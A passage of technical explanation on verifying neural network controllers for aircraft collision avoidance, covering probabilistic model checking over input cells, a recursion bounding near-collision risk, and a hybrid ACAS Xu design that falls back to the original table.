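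Other researchers feed the results of a proof directly into a probability, as in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. The MLEAP consortium describes the general approach, which applies probabilistic model checking to cells of the input space. For each cell $c$, a verifier finds the set $A(c)$ of advisories that the network might give there. The analysis then works backwards from a near collision. If $P_k(c)$ is an upper limit on the probability of a near collision within $k$ steps, then for any cell that is not already a near collision

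$$P_{k+1}(c) = \max_{a \in A(c)} \sum_{c'} T(c' \mid c, a)\,P_k(c'),$$

where $T$ is an upper limit on the chance of moving from anywhere in $c$ to the cell $c'$ after advisory $a$. Suppose the verifier cannot rule out either a climb or a descent in some cell. If the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 after a climb and 3 in 10,000 after a descent, the analysis uses 3 in 10,000.

For the cargo aircraft, this method would cover whole encounters, which the proof about single advisories does not. It requires a statistical model of how pilots and intruders behave, so the engineers would have to add a distribution for both to the ODD. An error in that model would affect the probability but not the verifier's sets of advisories, which the engineers could reuse with a corrected model.

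The hybrid ACAS Xu design by Damour and colleagues does not need such a model because it keeps the original table wherever the verifier cannot confirm the networks' advice. The runway detector has no table to fall back on, so the engineers would need an input map before they could include it in a probabilistic analysis. This map could be an image generator like the one for the taxiing aircraft.
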